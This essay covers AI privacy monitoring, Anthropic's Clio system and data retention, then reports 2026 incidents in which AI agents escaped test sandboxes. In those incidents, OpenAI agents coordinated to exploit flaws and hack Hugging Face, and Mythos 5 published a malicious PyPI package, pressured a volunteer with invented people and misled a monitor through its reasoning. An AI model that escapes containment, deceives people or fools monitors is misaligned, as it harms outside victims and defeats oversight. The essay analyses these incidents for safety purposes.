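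Neilson's claim that companies would have to "monitor everything" goes a bit too far. The bill explicitly doesn't require companies to search proactively for harmful content, apart from possible rules on child abuse material. A chatbot could also detect a threat and interrupt the conversation without any employee seeing it. But Neilson is probably right about the incentives, which exist with or without the bill. A company that fails to report a future killer faces lawsuits and public anger, but if it wrongly reports 14 innocent people, they may never find out who sent the police.

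Some evidence supports the fear that users will censor themselves. In 2016 the legal scholar Jonathon Penney found that visits to Wikipedia articles related to terrorism fell sharply after the 2013 revelations about American surveillance. That was government surveillance, so monitoring by a company could have a smaller effect. If people do hold back, safety also suffers, because someone who is afraid to mention a violent thought won't receive a crisis line's number.

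Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026) lists freedom of expression and protection against unreasonable search among the rights that the bill engages. Canadian law lets a government limit rights if it can justify the limits, so listing these rights doesn't mean the government thinks the bill violates them.

### The developers' reply

Developers can answer that almost every profession with a duty of confidentiality makes an exception for threats to life, and that a user planning a murder has no reasonable claim to secrecy. They also say their procedures limit the intrusion. OpenAI's reviewers work in secure systems under confidentiality rules, and only a small share of cases reach deeper investigation.

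The argument for storing data rests on harder evidence. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) quotes Anthropic as saying it had seen misuse ranging from fraud to sophisticated cyberattacks, some of which involved stolen customer credentials. A company would want Anthropic to notice if someone stole its account. Stored records can also help when an agent causes damage on its own, as some models did when they broke into outside systems during tests.

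This reply justifies some monitoring but doesn't establish how much. A developer can show that it has caught attackers by storing conversations, but nobody can tell from that whether storing them for 30 days is better than seven, or whether a classifier for violent language catches enough dangerous people to justify the false alarms. Outsiders would need the companies' real error rates to judge that.

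### Clio

Anthropic has built a system called Clio that lets its staff study how people use Claude without reading the conversations. *Clio* (2024) is the paper that introduced it, and *CLIOPATRA* (2026), which studies attacks on such systems, describes its main stages:

1. A language model reads each conversation and writes a short note on features such as what the user asked for. Its instructions are to leave out names and other identifying details.
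2. Software turns the notes into lists of numbers and groups similar ones into clusters.
3. A model writes a title and summary for each cluster. Clio discards clusters with too few conversations or users, for example fewer than 50 conversations.
4. Another model grades each summary for privacy from 1 (it contains something like a name or location) to 5 (only general details), so that Anthropic can remove the risky ones.
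5. Clio arranges the remaining clusters under broader headings for analysts to browse.

Suppose 300 accounts ask for slightly different versions of the same fake charity appeal. Each request looks like ordinary fundraising, but Clio would probably group them together, and an analyst would notice something odd. In 2024, Anthropic reported using Clio to find a network of accounts producing spam for search engines, although no single conversation had broken the rules. Clio can also reduce false alarms. Anthropic used it to discover that its classifiers were flagging harmless conversations about combat in the game Dungeons & Dragons.

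Clio would have been little help in the Tumbler Ridge case. The shooter's conversations would have ended up either in a large cluster about violence, whose summary would reveal nothing about her, or in a cluster so small that Clio discarded it. The same would happen to the conversations of a lone person trying to make a biological weapon. Clio protects privacy by hiding whatever is rare, and the most dangerous users are rare, so it can supplement the monitoring of individual accounts but can't replace it.

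Clio protects privacy with several imperfect filters in a row, without the mathematical guarantee of differential privacy. The filters use similar language models, which may make the same mistakes, and the Clio paper acknowledges that failures could be "correlated across stages". Three filters that each missed 10% of personal details would let through only one detail in 1,000 if their misses were independent, but more if they tended to miss the same details. The paper also warns that a summary could expose a community without identifying anyone in it. *CLIOPATRA*, a later paper by outside researchers, is about extracting private information from Clio's summaries.

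### Retention and reporting rules in late 2026

The rules depend a lot on who the customer is. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* covers consumers, and its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* covers business use of its most capable models.

| Service | Data | How long the company keeps it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, consumer plans | Chats the user deletes | Up to 30 days |
| | Chats the user allows for training, with identifying details removed | Up to 5 years |
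| | Chats that automated systems flag as breaking the rules | Up to 2 years |
| | Safety scores for those flagged chats | Up to 7 years |
| Anthropic's most capable models, business use | Prompts and answers | 30 days by default, with exceptions |
| OpenAI's business interface with zero data retention | Prompts and answers | Not kept after processing |

Both companies can keep data longer in some cases, such as when the law requires it. Deleting a chat doesn't remove its influence from a model that Anthropic has already trained on it.

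An automated flag is enough to trigger the retention periods for flagged chats. If Anthropic's classifiers were anything like the invented one in the base-rate example, most of the people whose scores the company kept for seven years would have done nothing wrong.

Anthropic introduced the 30-day rule for business customers on 9 June 2026 and at first offered no zero-retention option for these models. Banks, hospitals and law firms objected because they often can't let another company store their clients' data, and Microsoft restricted its own use of the models. In August OpenAI previewed an alternative called Private Safety Processing. Its software looks for patterns across related requests and sends OpenAI only a narrow safety signal, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). The customer has to provide the storage.

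Two weeks later Anthropic announced a similar system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which keeps the monitoring data in cloud storage that the customer controls and lets the customer decide who reviews anything suspicious. Anthropic planned to introduce the system in phases from the autumn and let eligible customers use Fable 5.1 with zero retention in the meantime. So the conflict between privacy and monitoring was partly an engineering problem, and engineers made progress on it once big customers complained.

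OpenAI's published rule is still to notify the police of an imminent and credible risk to others, under the looser criteria O'Leary described. If a teenager is in acute distress, OpenAI may alert parents who have linked their account to the child's, and it tells them only what they need to know to help.

Anthropic changed its retention rule after talking to more than 100 business customers. Claude users on consumer plans can delete their chats and refuse to let Anthropic train on them, but they can't move the safety records into their own storage.

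## AI models that broke into outside systems during tests

Between July and September 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google disclosed that their models had broken into the systems of real organisations that nobody had told them to attack. Developers' monitoring of conversations is meant to catch a different problem, people misusing the models.

These incidents all happened during tests of hacking ability. In a typical test, called a capture-the-flag exercise, the tester hides a piece of information on a simulated network, and the model has to break in and retrieve it. The model is supposed to work inside a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. Developers usually switch off the filters that block hacking requests to find out what the model could do without them.

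| Developer | Intrusions | What the models entered | How they came to light | Disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | July 2026 | Hugging Face, a customer's application on the cloud platform Modal, OpenAI's own research systems | Hugging Face reported an attack on 16 July; an OpenAI security alert on 19 July led to OpenAI's agents | 21 July |
| Anthropic | January 2026, then from April | Three organisations' systems, plus outside systems in a fourth incident | Anthropic searched its old test records after OpenAI's disclosure | 30 July; fourth incident on 9 September |
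| Meta | Before August 2026 | One unnamed company | The testing company says it notified all affected developers in late July | 5 August |
| Google | May 2026 | Three companies | The same notice in late July | 18 September |

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) gives the most detail on how the models behaved. An outside company built the tests in all four of Anthropic's incidents. Anthropic's first statement, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), identifies the company as Irregular. Anthropic and Irregular had misunderstood each other, so the test machines had internet access while the prompt told Claude they had none. In one incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target and got into a database containing several hundred rows of that company's data.

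Irregular had also tested the Meta and Google models, so its mistake let models from three developers break into outside systems. Meta blamed a configuration error, according to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). Google said Gemini stopped each time it detected that it had entered a real company's systems, according to The Straits Times' *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (2026).

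OpenAI's models had no open internet connection. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that agents working on separate tests found a way to message each other through a shared software server. They then used previously unknown flaws to reach the internet and looked for answers to their test on Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets. They ran code on dozens of its servers and took some private data. According to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), thousands of agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages.

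Most of the agents already had the correct answer but kept attacking because they had read online that the test also checked how they found it. OpenAI's version didn't check this, so the attack gained them nothing. Some agents read the messages and declined to take part, and one wrote that the others' behaviour was "clearly unethical".

In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the outside investigators calls the attack a major warning shot, and perhaps the last one. Existential-risk researchers are alarmed mainly that agents coordinated for days against their developer's restrictions. But the agents were trying to pass a test, which is quite different from planning to take power.

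The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had an incident between 25 and 28 July. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) says agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 test runs. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 invented several people and used them to press a volunteer to accept malicious code into a public software project, but the volunteer refused. AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic leaving a test machine and shut down the tests within about an hour.

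### Security and alignment as methods

Security specialists usually assume a hostile person who wants to steal data or trick a model, and they work out how that person might succeed. Alignment researchers ask what goals the system itself pursues, which could be worrying even if every user meant well. The distinction has never been perfect, because security staff also have to plan for employees who abuse legitimate access, and a model that exceeds its limits is much like such an employee.

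A little arithmetic shows how the two kinds of work fit together. Suppose testers run $n$ tests, the model tries to attack outside systems in a fraction $p$ of them, and the containment fails in a fraction $q$. Then

$$\text{expected intrusions} = n \times p \times q$$

With 100,000 tests, $p$ at 1% and $q$ at 0.1%, the testers should expect one intrusion. Alignment researchers try to lower $p$ and security specialists try to lower $q$. A tenfold reduction in either would lower the expected number of intrusions to 0.1.

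But the formula assumes that the two failures are independent, whereas OpenAI's agents caused the containment to fail by searching for flaws in it. A more persistent and capable model can raise both numbers at once. AISI, by contrast, deliberately allowed internet access in its tests, so $q$ was effectively 1 and only the model's conduct could prevent harm. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs, or 21%, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

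Anthropic's own figure is much lower, at six harmful runs among the first 141,006 it reviewed. But those were runs in which Claude might have had internet access, and in most of them it may have had none. The 21% is a better guide to what Mythos 5 did when it could reach the internet, though it comes from a small number of runs of a difficult test.

### One incident, two investigations

The worst behaviour in Anthropic's own tests also came from Mythos 5. While trying to get into a fictional company's network, it published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. PyPI removed the package within an hour, but 15 outside systems had already run it. One belonged to a security company and leaked login details, which the model used to enter the company's database.

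The security questions were how the test machine reached the internet, what Claude got into, whom Anthropic had to warn, and which control should have stopped Claude. The immediate cause was the misconfigured test environment, and Anthropic found that it had relied largely on that one layer of defence. Nobody had checked the connection before the runs or watched them as they happened, and the prompt put no limits on where Claude could look.

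Many security specialists would explain these incidents entirely as security failures. Ross McKerchar's *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, written for the security company Sophos, describes the OpenAI incident as a failure of containment whose outcome still depended on decades-old security fundamentals. It draws the same lessons from Anthropic's incident.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes the remedies. Outside testers must now seal the sandbox by default, check it before every evaluation, make sure the exercise has a solution, and use a monitor that ends any run that goes out of bounds. They should also write limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet"), since a statement such as "You do not have internet access" may be false.

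Alignment researchers asked what the model believed about its situation, and whether it would have acted differently had it known the truth. In July, Anthropic largely accepted Claude's written reasoning, which repeatedly described the internet as a simulation, and judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It withdrew that judgement in September after several experiments.

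In one, researchers took the results that Mythos 5 had received from its tools and showed them one at a time to fresh copies of the model. The copies judged 79% of the results to be evidence of real systems. In its reasoning during the incident, the original model had clearly recognised such evidence in about 1% of steps and described it as part of the simulation in 72%. The comparison is slightly unfair because the researchers asked the copies directly, while the original model had to raise the question itself. That could explain why the original model often didn't mention whether the systems were real, but not why it so often mistook evidence of real systems for part of the simulation.

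The researchers also replayed the incident from just before the model committed to its plan, with stronger signs that the internet was real. The model then acknowledged in 88% of replays that its target might be real, up from about 11%, but it went ahead in about 45% of replays with or without the stronger signs. A blunt statement that the host was live on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by its original route, but in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated way to upload the package.

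Reminders about which systems were in scope quickly lost their effect. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing in its context, but 40% of the time when the reminder was three turns old.

Anthropic concluded that the model was biased in its reasoning, discounting evidence that its surroundings were real, and reckless in pursuing its task. The company found no sign that the model had a goal of its own or tried to hide what it did.

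The researchers couldn't trace the biased reasoning to a single cause in training, but they found that Anthropic now regrets releasing a version of Mythos 5 that hadn't practised on impossible tasks that rewarded it for giving up. Anthropic had also trained a version with this practice, but released the other because staff found it more usable. It has since added more of these tasks, removed training tasks that rewarded cheating and written new tests based on the incidents.

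In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. These rates don't predict behaviour in ordinary use, because the program running the simulation was designed to provoke bad behaviour. The newer models did harm only after correctly stating that the environment was fake. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behave better because of improved training or because they can tell that they are being tested. The same doubt applies to the finding in Kovacs's *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (2026) that Mythos 5.2 escaped from sandboxes less often in controlled tests.

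One alignment result is directly useful to security staff. Anthropic uses a language model to monitor agents by reading records of their work afterward. This monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the written reasoning in the records misled it into treating everything as simulated. When the researchers removed the reasoning and left the actions, it flagged about half. Models' explanations were also misleading in the hiring experiments, where they left out the influence of race.

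Anthropic believes that a properly sealed network would have prevented its incidents, which is a good reason to fix networks first. That fix would not have helped at AISI, where the connection was intentional, and OpenAI's agents escaped a sandbox that OpenAI had tested. Agents that do useful work for customers will also often need internet access.

### What existential-risk research has taken from security

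Security teams have long investigated their failures without assigning blame and published the results so that others can fix the same flaws. Anthropic cites this "blameless postmortem" culture in its July statement. The non-profit METR wants developers to log every case of agent misbehaviour and investigate the most serious ones, preferably with independent researchers, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Security investigators normally stop once they find the flaw that let the attacker in, but METR also wants to know what motivated the agent and how training produced that motive.

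Another borrowed idea is least privilege, which Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out in 1975. Under this principle, every user and program should have only the access it needs for its job. OpenAI's sandboxes had no internet connection, but they could reach a server that did, and a flaw in that server let the agents out. OpenAI has since added barriers so that compromising one program is not enough to reach the internet. Anthropic has cut the number of human and automated accounts with permanent access to model weights or customer data. AISI now requires its testers to justify internet access, which they used to get by default.

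Existential-risk researchers care about weights because whoever steals them can run the model without any of the developer's safeguards, and the developer can't take the stolen copy back. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Sella Nevo and colleagues at the research organisation RAND defined five security levels by the strongest attacker a developer could probably stop.

| Level | Attacker | Rough budget for the attack |
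|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts | $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state agencies in routine operations | $10 million |
| 5 | The most capable states, making the theft a top priority | $1 billion |

Some protections are simple. If the weights take up a terabyte and the developer limits outgoing data to one megabyte per second, copying them out takes about 12 days, which gives security staff time to notice. The top level of security is much harder to reach, and the RAND researchers thought it would take years of work and help from governments.

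Policymakers and developers have both used the scale. Google DeepMind's 2025 safety framework recommends levels 2 to 4, with higher levels for more dangerous capabilities. The third draft of the EU's Code of Practice called for level 3. The final version instead calls on developers to specify which attackers they are guarding against, including insiders and groups outside government.

The levels measure protection against theft, so a developer could reach a high one and still let its own models attack other people. But the incidents make weight security more urgent, because OpenAI's agents gained administrator access to one of the company's research clusters from the inside and worked in far greater numbers than any group of dishonest employees.

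### Who should have cyber-capable models

Finding a flaw to fix takes much the same skill as finding one to exploit. Anthropic limits its Mythos model to vetted organisations and puts filters on the models it sells to everyone else.

Hugging Face's staff tried to defend against the attack with a model from an AI lab, but the model's guardrails hindered them, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says AI models escaped control, hacked Hugging Face* (2026). They switched to a downloadable model from the Chinese company Z.ai. In Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, calls for "broad access to AI for every defender, everywhere".

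When researchers ran Anthropic's hacking filters on the records of three incidents, the filters were triggered near the start, probably because the instructions described an offensive exercise. Blocking the activity at that point would have prevented the intrusions, but it would also have stopped a security student doing the same exercise legitimately.

The case for restricting access is that a company can't tell a defender from an attacker by reading a request. Defenders also have to install a repair on every system, because an attacker needs only one that was missed. Hugging Face is well known and could easily have passed a vetting process, so its experience supports faster vetting more than access for everyone. Restriction is harder to justify for volunteers like the one who rejected Mythos 5's code. Much of the world's software depends on them, and they have no security department to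 apply on their behalf.

Restrictions may also work only for a while. OpenAI expects other models, including open-source ones, to reach comparable abilities soon, and a developer that publishes a model's weights can't limit who uses them. A delay still helps if defenders use it to repair their systems.

### How much to publish

OpenAI published a 37-page technical report in August, and the non-profits METR and Redwood Research released a 91-page analysis the same day, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Meta disclosed much less. In a report for the American broadcaster NPR, *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error*, Huo (2026) calls Meta's statement brief and vague. Mann, in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, cites a source who said the model had also changed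 the victim's internal systems.

TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (2026) criticizes Google for keeping its incident quiet for months. Four months passed between the intrusions and the first news report, but if Google learned of them only from Irregular's notice, it was silent for about seven weeks. Google did make sure the three companies knew.

Developers have decent reasons to hold details back. A full account of a new attack can help the next attacker, so security researchers normally tell a software maker about a flaw before they tell the public. Victims may not want anyone to know they were vulnerable, which was Anthropic's stated reason for releasing only one transcript at first. Disclosure also carries legal risk, and the November lawsuit against the developers cites the intrusions. An account published quickly may also need revision, as Anthropic's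 July diagnosis did six weeks later.

The best argument for publishing is that OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face attack led Anthropic to search its own records. The two victims Anthropic had managed to contact by 30 July hadn't noticed anything, and might never have found out without OpenAI's announcement. The announcement didn't need technical detail to have this effect, so a developer could announce an incident promptly and publish the method later.

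Voluntary disclosure also gives the developer control over what outside reviewers can publish. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted METR's October review of part of its risk report, but removed nothing. The investigators at OpenAI had six days on its premises. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) say in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond the redactions they point out. Such statements are helpful, but readers can't learn from them about a review that a company blocked altogether. In an August letter about Meta's incident, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) called for federal rules on testing, containment and disclosure.

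### The objection from safety engineering

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, previously assessed the safety of systems such as nuclear plants. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West accuse AI laboratories and AI safety organisations of "safety revisionism", by which they mean using the language of safety engineering while replacing its methods with vaguer ones, and deciding for themselves how much risk the public should bear.

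The older standards are demanding. Under IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, equipment at the highest level that operates continuously must fail dangerously less than once in 100 million hours. If engineers see no failures in $T$ hours of testing, they can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about $3/T$. To demonstrate the required rate by testing alone, they would need

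$$T = \frac{3}{10^{-8}} = 3 \times 10^{8} \text{ hours}$$

or about 34,000 years. So they also have to show, from the design and the way they built it, why the equipment should work. Nobody can yet do this for a large language model, since nobody fully understands how its parameters produce its behaviour.

The intrusions support part of the criticism. Safety engineers verify a barrier before they rely on it, but for months nobody verified that Irregular's test machines were offline. Anthropic says its pre-release checks gave no warning of misalignment this severe.

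AI safety researchers can reply that they are adopting engineering methods, such as the fault trees that AISI uses. Some also write safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Nuclear operators have long had to produce safety cases that convince a regulator, but frontier AI developers still largely decide for themselves what counts as safe enough.

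Another reply is that the traditional methods don't cover the whole problem. Unlike a faulty valve, which can't search for a way round its backup, OpenAI's agents searched for flaws in their containment and shared what they found. Security specialists are used to opponents that adapt, and alignment researchers study why a model would become one. Khlaaf could accept this and still say that a system nobody can assess doesn't belong in a weapon or a power station. That seems right for such uses, but it isn't a reason to stop studying the models, which companies already sell for other purposes.

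Developers would do better to claim less about their models' safety. Jurkovic and colleagues tentatively agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its models' misalignment was low as of July 2026, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Nuclear regulators also apply lighter rules to small research reactors because their power is limited, but unlike AI models, those reactors don't become more powerful every few months.
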